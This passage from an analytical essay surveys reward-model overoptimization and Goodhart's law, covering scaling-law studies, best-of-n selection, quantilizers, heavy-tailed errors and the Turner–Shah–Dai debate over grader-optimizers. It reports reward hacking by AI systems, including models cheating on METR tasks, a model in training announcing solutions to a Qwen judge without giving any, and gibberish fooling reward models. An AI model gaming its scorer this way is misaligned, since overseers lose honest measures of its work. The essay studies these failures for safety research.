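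The gold model made the experiment affordable but is also its main weakness. Like the proxies, it is a learned reward model, so it may share their errors. If both overrate long answers, for example, padding will raise both scores and look like real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the gap between the gold labels and what people want. Real quality could therefore peak earlier than the gold score did.

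### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that adjust the chatbot directly to fit people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

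Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one after repeating the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The largest gain in gold score followed:

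best gain ≈ c₀ + c₁·√(ln M)

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants fitted to the results. The square root of ln M grows very slowly, rising only 25%, from 2.83 to 3.55, as M goes from 3,000 to 300,000. The theory behind the formula also implies that a developer with more data can safely optimize a little harder. The appropriate KL divergence grows with ln M, so it rises by about 4.6 nats when the amount of data increases a hundredfold.

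The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a formula using the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, and one using ln M itself explained 99.0%. Statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two, though they favored the square root for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. A gain proportional to M, or to the square root of M, fitted much worse in every case. The same pattern appeared a little less clearly when noise changed a third of the labels.

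Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from an existing language model, rather than training one against their proxies. They then either picked the highest-scoring answers or calculated what would happen if high-scoring answers became more probable. Picking the best of 8,192 answers moves only about 8 nats from the original model. A proxy could still overrate a bad answer in the pool, but optimization couldn't produce new kinds of bad answers, as the gibberish attack did. The results are therefore more informative about moderate selection than about long training runs. The study also used no human labels, so it's unclear how closely the curves match people's judgments.

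### Frontier models that exploit their scorers

Capable AI systems now find weaknesses in scorers even in tests meant to measure something else. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. If a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, the evaluator can count the attempt as a success or a failure, and enough such attempts will change the estimate.

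Most scorers in tests like these are programs, such as ones that run a model's code and check the output. They have no learned concept of good work, so exploiting them isn't evidence that learned value concepts are fragile. The run with a Qwen judge is a better example because the judge was a language model. It accepted answers from a model in training that had begun announcing solutions without giving any.

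The cheating affects how far the 2022 curves can be extended. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once models were able to. A model that exploits a badly written test doesn't necessarily have that ability, but the cheating makes it harder to assume that today's models lack it.

### Why a little steering helped and a lot did harm

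Light selection mostly rejects answers that are plainly worse than the others, and even a mediocre judge can do that. After a lot of selection, the judge has to detect small differences between answers that it scores highly, though it was trained mostly on much easier choices.

Random errors alone need not make quality fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that are unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, even past the point where extra length helps. This error hardly matters when an optimizer chooses among ten ordinary answers, because none of them is extremely long.

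A judge's errors also matter more when the system being judged can adapt to them. Delphi chose among sentences from a fixed generator and weighted game records that people and programs had already produced, so overrating a sentence or an action led to only one bad choice. Reinforcement learning can make a rare error common, because it trains the system to repeat whatever the judge overrates.

Collecting new labels as the answers change should slow this process. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split the same optimization into k rounds and train a new proxy for each, the final gold score rises by b·d·ln k. They didn't test this, and they assumed that a and b would stay the same from round to round. But if the calculation is roughly right, much of the harm comes from optimizing against a proxy trained on answers unlike the ones it now scores.

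The better results with moral judgment models are therefore probably due to weaker optimization rather than a better grasp of values. Delphi's approval of genocide gives no reason to expect it to withstand more optimization than a reward model. Researchers could test this with the story experiment by having Delphi choose among 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidate sentences and asking people to rate the resulting stories. The ratings would probably rise at first, and the point at which they began to fall would show how much optimization Delphi can withstand.

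## Why stronger optimization should find a value model's errors

In the reward-model experiments, answers got better and then worse as optimization continued. AI safety researchers had predicted this kind of decline with an argument that has five premises:

1. The value model has errors.
2. Some of these errors score higher than the best genuine options.
3. The optimizer can reach those errors.
4. The optimizer aims at the score.
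5. Nothing corrects the optimizer on the way.

If all five are true, enough optimization will end in a bad option with an excellent score.

Some researchers dispute that premise 4 holds for agents that have learned their own values, and premise 5 depends on how well developers can repair a value model. The first three premises concern only the value model and the search.

### Errors that tests don't find

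Premise 1 is hardly in doubt, since every value model that researchers have tested thoroughly has made mistakes. But a model can have errors that even a very large test misses. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post about adversarial inputs, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in many dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million test points. But its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid with most of its axes too short or too long, so it cut through the spheres and put some points on the wrong side. The error rate was probably below about one in three million, given the test result, but a search can still find errors that rare.

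Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove such errors. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that ordinary training would leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, that a powerful intelligence could find them, and that nobody would solve this before people tried to build human-level AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that a large enough network with enough data could learn to resist altered images if its training included them. The post tentatively favors Christiano's view. Even if he is right, premise 1 is still true of current value models.

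### What a larger sample finds

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is a bad option that outscores everything else. An optimizer that draws n candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose a bad option whenever the sample contains one:

P(bad choice) = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

The third column of the table gives this probability. For the last column, suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 is excellent and scores slightly higher than the bad ones.

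| Candidates | KL (nats) | Bad choice if the error scores highest | Bad choice if an excellent option scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.0% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.5% | 0.0004% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 63% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 99.995% | practically 0 |

The KL figures come from the usual formula for best-of-n sampling. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit, which can be higher than the exact value. For example, if the bad option is a single sentence with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being produced by the original system, a system that always produces it has a KL divergence from the original of only ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats.

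The argument fails if premise 2 is false. In the last column, the value model makes the same error just as often, but a large search is safer than a small one because it almost always finds something excellent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a value model overrates every option by the same amount. All its scores are wrong, but its ranking is perfect, so optimization does no harm.

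Ties fall between these cases. Moral classifiers can produce them because their probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the optimizer breaks ties at random, then with the frequencies above, about 1% of large searches would end in a bad choice, and drawing more candidates would not change that rate.

The evidence for premise 2 is strong for reward models, because Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that scored far higher than GPT-5's answers. This compares gibberish with good answers, not the best possible ones, but a genuine answer would have to outscore GPT-5's by a very wide margin to beat the gibberish. There is much less evidence for moral judgment models. Delphi approved of genocide under certain conditions, but nobody reported whether it rated genocide above ordinary good deeds.

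### Whether the optimizer can get there

A reward model can wrongly give a very high score to text that ordinary training is unlikely to find. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a gradient-guided search to find 133-token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored highly. The chatbot Llama 2-chat gave the best of these strings a probability of about e^(−1340), so it would need about 10^582 attempts to write it by chance. Training the chatbot to write it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, so ordinary training provides little incentive to produce it.

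Short, simple exploits, such as the near-empty replies a model began writing when Qwen2.5-72B graded its answers, are much easier to reach. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect them to be a problem. It analyzes an ideal statistical imitator of a trusted person, and an optimizer that a KL limit keeps close to the imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, the training data leaves the person's behavior uncertain, so the imitator gives some probability to many behaviors, and more to simple ones. Behavior that gets nearly the maximum score tends to be simple. If it takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator might give it a probability of roughly one in a million, and switching to it would add only about 14 nats of KL divergence, however long it lasted. The KL limit therefore has to be fairly tight, and developers can relax it only extremely slowly as the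 imitator's training data grows. Real language models only approximate this imitator, so the result is a reason for concern but doesn't measure how they behave.

An optimizer can also find an exploit by changing a few words of a system's instructions. Wahi reports that automatically revising a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system identified defects no more precisely than before.

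Premise 3 is therefore true of only some errors, depending on how probable the error was at the start and how the optimizer searches. Reinforcement learning can reach errors that sampling can't if the score rises gradually along the way, as it did for the gibberish attack.

### Goodhart's law and its kinds

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

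Regressional Goodhart occurs when the score is the true value plus random noise. The highest-scoring options tend to have both high true value and favorable noise, so their true value is usually lower than their score. If value and noise follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Any imperfect value model has this problem, but with bell-curve noise it doesn't make further optimization harmful.

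In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary winds but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Delphi's approval of genocide may have been this kind of mistake. *Embedded Agency* warns that such a breakdown is harder to anticipate than noise because it can happen suddenly as a system becomes more powerful.

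Causal Goodhart occurs when an optimizer changes the score without changing whatever made the score a good sign of quality. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Padding an answer would likewise raise its score without improving it if, as Gao and colleagues suggest, long answers tend to be good only because they are informative.

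Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. According to a story from colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The same problem would arise if a value model scored the outputs of an AI system that understood the model's weaknesses and exploited them.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually does harm. In its model, people want more of each of the world's attributes, but resources are limited. A robot maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes. It can always raise its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one, so if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

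Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and the others at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the system can still increase revenue and engagement, so it continues until they are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

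The theorem has three main conditions besides the incomplete objective:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. This is usually true if people care less about each attribute the more of it they have.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains.
- The robot must keep optimizing until it reaches the highest possible score or approaches it.

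Under these conditions, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the example is modest because reducing diversity and well-being below zero would free no more resources.

Learned value models probably don't meet the theorem's central assumption, that the objective completely ignores something people care about. As Grace argued, they are more likely to get many things slightly wrong than to leave one out. If a value model gives well-being too little weight, but some, the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. It fits better when the judge has no information about part of the result, as with the image generator whose reward depended only on legible words. Similarly, a moral judgment model that is given a short description of a plan can't account for consequences the description leaves out.

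Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a case where a person regularly gives the robot a new objective, so premise 5 is false. People can then keep gaining if each objective includes the attributes they currently care about most, the robot wastes no resources, and the world changes slowly enough between updates. If the robot may waste resources, people can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

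### Heavy and light tails

A value model may instead take everything into account but make errors of varying size. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and find that the effect of optimization depends on how common very large errors are. An error is light-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

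Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can't guarantee good results when the score is heavy-tailed. In that case, a system can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If true value is light-tailed, such a system is hardly better than the original, because its high average comes from rare, enormous errors in the score. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

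For example, suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², which makes the errors heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million. A system that makes such errors in 1% of its outputs gains at least 10 points on average and moves only about 0.08 nats. If it instead makes errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it still gains at least 10 points but moves only about 0.00015 nats. If the chance is e^(−x), the errors are light-tailed, and either strategy gains about 10 points but moves the system about 10 nats.

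Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can work when true value and error are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit. Under those assumptions, results keep improving without limit as a developer gradually weakens the penalty. Their theorem about heavy tails doesn't need independence, but it establishes only that bad systems with high scores exist, and they acknowledge that training may not lead to such systems.

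El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied an optimizer that keeps only the highest-scoring fraction of the options. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the score remains a useful guide until selection becomes extremely strict. If the errors have heavy tails that follow a power law, such as 1/x², the score and true value can become negatively correlated among the top options, so stricter selection does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that in such cases, a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value makes it safe to select the top 14% but no smaller fraction, and that selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Human annotators agree with one another much less than that about moral questions.

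The reward models that researchers have examined seem to give light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two reward models, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with one of them, Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's result on random strings was ambiguous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so its experiments had to add heavy-tailed errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and samples can miss very rare errors.

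Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. If errors were both independent and light-tailed, overoptimization wouldn't occur, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Moral judgment models probably violate independence too. A feeble excuse can mislead a model into approving an act only if the act needs an excuse, so errors of this kind are concentrated among bad options.

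When errors depend on true value, even reassuring averages guarantee little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true value, but very large errors are most common among the worst options. In their example, the true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. A cap on the score would prevent huge errors, but bad options could still outnumber good ones among those scoring near the cap.

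### Optimizing less

The main reply to the argument is that developers don't have to optimize so hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by probability. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 1%, or some other fraction.

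A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of actions makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An error with a base rate of one in 100,000 therefore occurs in at most one choice in 1,000, while an optimizer that takes the best of a million would choose it almost every time. Heavy tails don't weaken this guarantee, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size.

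A limit on KL divergence protects much less. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% moves ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base distribution. Another system that moved the same distance could raise the probability of the same error from one in 100,000 to 46%. This agrees with Wahi's more general conclusion that distance from the original system doesn't by itself determine how vulnerable an optimization method is.

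This protection reduces performance. If the scores are accurate and follow a bell curve, the top 1% of options average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.86. Taking the best of 100 also makes no option more than 100 times as likely, but it averages only 2.51. This is consistent with Taylor's proof that quantilizers are the best strategies under this kind of limit. The limit also applies to very good options, so if one plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts.

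The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. *when to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget to penalize some failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If 2% of a person's likely actions are disasters that the value model ranks above everything else, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will choose only disasters. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A risk of one in 1,000 per choice becomes a 63% chance of at least one error in 1,000 choices, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

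*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed reward is false in some states of the world. Suppose 1,000 states seem to offer at least 90% of the maximum reward, and the observed reward is false in at most 100 of them. An agent that chooses one of the 1,000 at random and stays there gets at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the maximum true reward on average. A maximizer might settle in one of the states with a false reward and get no true reward. The guarantee can be much weaker if the agent has to spend a lot of time traveling between good states.

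Other methods limit optimization in different ways. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how strongly it selects for high scores on each prompt, based on how the scores are distributed near the maximum. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) subtracts a penalty from the proxy's score to get a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, then optimizes that bound. This prevents a loss, but sometimes the method can't find an improvement it can guarantee even though a better system exists.

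None of these methods makes the value model more accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, recommends combining limits on optimization with changes to the reward. A developer who wants better results from a quantilizer can pick from a smaller fraction, such as the top 0.1% instead of the top 1%. In the bell-curve example, this would raise the average from 2.67 to 3.37 standard deviations, but it could make errors up to ten times as common. That may be acceptable if the worst error is a clumsy essay, but not if it is a catastrophe.

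## Whether an agent with learned values would attack its own judgment

Quantilizers limit how hard an AI system selects for a high score. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a series of 2022 essays that a well-designed agent wouldn't aim at the score at all. If he is right, premise 4 is false for such an agent, and it could have serious flaws in its judgment without searching for them.

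### Agents that aim at a grade

Turner starts with a two-part design, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose developers want a lot of diamonds. The grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and the actor's only motive is to find the plan with the highest rating. Even if the developers succeed in giving the actor this motive, it doesn't care about diamonds. It will choose a plan that tricks the grader over one that makes diamonds if the trick gets a higher rating. Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimizer.

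The grader can be a machine that the actor could tamper with, or a calculation inside the agent, such as an estimate of how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan if he thought about it for a while. An agent can rate its plans without being a grader-optimizer. When Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he is using the ratings to have a good day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

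The top-rated plan usually looks better than it is, an effect called the optimizer's curse or regressional Goodhart. If a grader rates three equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors, it overrates the winner by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With a thousand plans, the average rises to 3.24. Turner fears something much worse, because a large enough set of real-world plans will include some that manipulate the grader. Even if the grader were a group of enhanced people who studied each plan for 5,000 years, he thinks some plan would impair their thinking and make them give it an enormous score.

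Wei Dai replied that if he were the grader, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers. If he still couldn't evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that the actor would still fool the grader unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. Dai's policy makes the grader's job easier, since the grader can refuse a suspicious plan without understanding the trick, but the refusals have to be reliable for every plan the actor can think of. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

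He expects the same trouble with goals as simple as planting flowers or moving a strawberry. He concludes that the difficulty comes from aiming an agent at evaluations and has little to do with how complicated human values are. A grader can't be tricked if it gives 1 point for one exact plan, such as sitting in a chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and nothing for any other. But its designers must already know the right plan, so they can't use it to get an AI to solve a problem they couldn't solve themselves.

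### The two children

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this son "evaluation-child". In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him "value-child".

The two boys act alike at first. But evaluation-child plans by consulting a model of his mother's judgment, and he gradually learns its weaknesses. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that put him near the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings than they deserve. He starts working a little less and spending more time near the gym. When he is much smarter, and still has exactly the motives his mother chose, he finds that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes the model return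 a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work. On his first day at school, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in math class and learn less, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He uses his evaluation of the situation to help him decide, but he isn't trying to raise it.

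Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. A commenter, tailcalled, imagined him reading some popular neuroscience, asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, and dying from the operation. Turner agreed that this could happen, and that value-child would be overrating the plan. He claims only that value-child, unlike evaluation-child, doesn't look for plans he will overrate.

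### Why Turner thinks values don't have to be robust

Turner thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each of which operates in certain situations. A person who values candy may reach for it on seeing it, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If she stopped salivating at the word, she would still value candy. People who value slightly different things may also act in much the same way. Turner thinks that someone fanatical about pink diamonds and someone fanatical about white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an agent that cared only about evaluations of diamonds would not.

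This is his answer to the claim that any imperfection in an AI's values leads to disaster. A grader has to judge correctly every plan its opponent might submit, whereas a value guides the agent's search for plans, and nothing inside the agent is attacking it. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner concludes that robust grading is unnecessary as well as extremely hard.

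An agent that can think about its own thinking has a further protection. Charles Foster, who commented on the essays, pointed out that such an agent can consider what would happen if it used a certain planning method, as well as if it carried out a certain plan. If it considered searching all possible plans for the one it rated highest, it would predict that the search would find a plan that fooled it. Being fooled means fewer diamonds, so an agent that wants diamonds has a reason not to run the search. People do something similar when they decide not to shop while hungry.

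Turner illustrates his alternative with a short program that he calls preliminary. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. But each accepted change still raises the plan's evaluation, so if a series of small changes led to a plan that the agent overrated, the program would follow them, much as reinforcement learning did in the gibberish attack. The program is safer than a search of all plans only if such changes rarely come up or the agent recognizes where they lead.

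### Who decides what counts as an exploit

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner had merely hidden the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an AI that values "diamonds" as the AI understands them. If the two concepts differ, the AI may find what it considers a marvelous new way to make diamonds, while the programmer sees it exploiting an edge case. A grader-optimizer disappoints the programmer in the same way when its grader's concept differs from the programmer's. The AI that values diamonds seems free of internal conflict only because the account leaves out the programmer.

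Byrnes also thought that Turner was objecting to simple graders that never change. A grader that compared a plan with a billion remembered patterns could lose a few and still work as well, just as a person can lose one habit and still value candy. After they talked further, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that he meant agents whose only or main aim is the grader's output.

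The point about concepts still holds after that clarification. Turner answered a similar objection by arguing that an agent can have different values from someone else without searching for the places where they differ. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that he will hate. He conceded that an AI that valued paper clips would systematically choose plans that were bad for people who valued love, but he thought the cause would be competition for resources, not the optimizer's curse. That distinction is fair, but the plans would be bad for those people in either case.

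Foster distinguished two stages that a judgment about a plan can have, predicting the plan's outcome and scoring that outcome, which helps clarify which errors an agent can catch. An agent that wants good outcomes has reason to correct its predictions, because wrong ones make it do worse by its own standards. It has no such reason to correct the score, which *is* its standard. An AI that wants diamonds will want to know if a salesman is offering it glass. If training instead taught it to want clear, pretty rocks, it may knowingly collect quartz, and it will not find anything wrong however much it reflects on its goal.

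Delphi's approval of genocide belongs mainly to the second kind. The question stipulated that everybody would be happy, so Delphi didn't have to predict anything. It gave that happiness far too much weight. An agent whose values made the same error wouldn't feel it was being fooled, unless it had other values that objected.

### Where the few plans come from

People rarely compare more than a few plans. Turner says he usually considers at most three, which seems much safer than searching through billions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that considering only three plans isn't safe in itself, because something in the agent has already selected them from a vast number of possibilities, and safety depends on what it selected them for.

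Turner agrees that most of the selection happens before the agent compares plans. In his account, the agent's values guide its habits and its quick judgments about what to think about next, and these determine which plans it considers. A sensible agent would avoid kinds of plans that it expected to exploit its own judgment. His defense therefore depends much more on how the agent's values shape the search than on the small number of plans it compares.

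Comparing only a few plans does help if the errors are rare. In the earlier example, where one plan in 100,000 is terrible and gets the highest score, comparing 100,000 plans led to a terrible choice 63% of the time. An agent that thinks of three plans at random will make such a choice in about three decisions out of 100,000, or about 30 in a million. If one plan in a hundred were bad in this way, the agent would choose badly in about 3% of its decisions, even without searching for exploits.

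Dai doubted that the errors are so rare, since people don't search all possible thoughts either, and they still join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. He thinks many of these ideologies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come across just as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most such cases someone else is optimizing ideas to win over victims. But he said Dai's examples had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed.

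Parts of a single mind can mislead each other too. In one of Turner's examples, a person's desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase will stimulate the economy, which appeals to their altruism. Turner expects a sufficiently smart agent to settle such conflicts among its values. If he is wrong, an agent with several learned values could produce for itself the kind of weak excuses that fooled Delphi.

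Dai also worried that if an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan outperforms one that doesn't, competition will push developers to build the first kind. Turner thinks the searching AI would do worse, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort defending its judgment against plans that its own search produced. He is probably right about searches of *all* plans, but no real system could run one. His argument is weaker when a developer finds that comparing 1,000 plans gives better results than comparing three, as often happens with moderate best-of-n sampling. Turner said he had no method for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

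### Whether instilling a value is any easier

Shah mainly objected that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a perfectly instilled value. The mother might instead raise "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Or developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward an AI for a plan that produced the pictures, and so teach it to want pictures.

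Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, since someone who lost one diamond-related habit would still make diamonds. Shah agreed but said he meant a different kind of error. An agent that wants pictures of diamonds has a wrong value, rather than an incomplete version of the right one, and will pursue it with all its intelligence. He added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the actor can't exploit its remaining errors.

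Foster defended Turner by comparing what developers have to get right in each case. With a grader-optimizer, they have to make the actor want high ratings and also build a grader that it can't fool. With an agent that values diamonds, they only have to instil that value. Even if everything goes as planned, the grader-optimizer still has a motive to manipulate its grader, while the agent that values diamonds doesn't. Shah answered that two small errors can be better than one large one. He would be happy with an AI that really pursued what he now values, so the question for him was whether it is harder to build a good enough grader or to instil a value accurately enough. He challenged Foster to describe a way for a grader-optimizer to fail that had no counterpart for an agent with its own values.

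Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which of the two is harder. Foster's count shows that the grader-optimizer has an extra way to fail, but Shah is right that the count alone can't settle which design is safer. Shah also pointed out an advantage of the grader-optimizer. If its grader is a person who hasn't decided whether diamonds or sapphires are better, she can give the highest rating to a plan that helps her think about it, while an agent that already values diamonds won't wait for her to decide.

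Turner proposes instilling the value by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. He argues that the evaluations used in this training need to be right only about what the agent does during training, whereas a grader-optimizer's grader has to be right about everything the agent can imagine. Foster gave the example of an AI that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. Nobody had to define a backflip, and the trained system does backflips without using anyone's evaluation of them.

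Shah expects most AI systems in the near future to have direct goals of this kind, even when developers use graders to train them. He thinks developers still need good graders to notice when an agent is acquiring a value slightly different from the one they wanted.

### What training rewards

A training procedure can exploit a grader's errors even if the system being trained has no goal of doing so. The AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI analyzed this danger in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many safety proposals use a "helper", such as a reward model, to train or check a "main system" that acts in the world. The researchers used their own judgment to rate how able the main system would be to exploit the helper's errors and how much incentive it would have to do so.

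| Scheme | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI helpers that assist human judges, for example by debating | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

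Reinforcement learning on a reward model partly rewards the main system for exploiting the reward model's errors. People can correct the reward model during training, but the main system may find errors faster than they can fix them, or learn to trick the people as well. Models that assist human judges are meant to prevent such tricks, but they fail if an answer fools both the judge and the assisting model.

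Imitation training trains a system only to match what the demonstrators did, so no output can earn an unusually high score. The closest equivalent to exploiting the grader is memorizing the demonstrations, which is fairly harmless. FAR.AI warns that an imitator could still acquire goals of its own, which might give it a reason to deceive other tools. Imitation training also can't take a system much beyond human performance.

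Amplification is meant to overcome that limit by letting an imitator split a problem into questions and ask copies of itself to answer them. The imitator has a reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. But it shares their weaknesses, which makes such questions easier for it to find, and one corrupted answer could corrupt the rest.

An auditing tool gives the system no training signal, but developers still put some optimization pressure on the tool if they change their training whenever a system fails the audit. A system with long-term goals that knew about the audit might also try to pass it dishonestly. FAR.AI rates its ability to do so as low because it couldn't easily practice.

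Greater skill doesn't seem to remove these weaknesses. The researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, a Go program. It won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, while using less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. Giving KataGo more time to search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked. In 2023 the researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They counted it as solved if attackers couldn't practically cause a catastrophe.

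They worry less about errors in the main system than in the helper. A main system with good values might be able to repair its own weaknesses, but a flawed helper can give it bad values. This fits Turner's view that value-child would want to avoid being fooled, but it also means the mother's judgment matters more while she is raising him.

### Direct and indirect threats

Premise 4 can be true of the training procedure but false of the agent it produces. The model that learned to announce a solution to its Qwen judge without giving one didn't need to care about grades. Reinforcement learning keeps changing what happens in training, and moves it toward the judge's errors, so Turner's requirement that evaluations be right about what happens in training is harder to meet than it sounds.

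The searches for inputs that fool value models are direct evidence against reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model, best-of-n sampling with a large n, and planners that look for the plan a learned judge rates highest. Each of these methods selects for a high score, and how much harm that does depends on premises 1 to 3.

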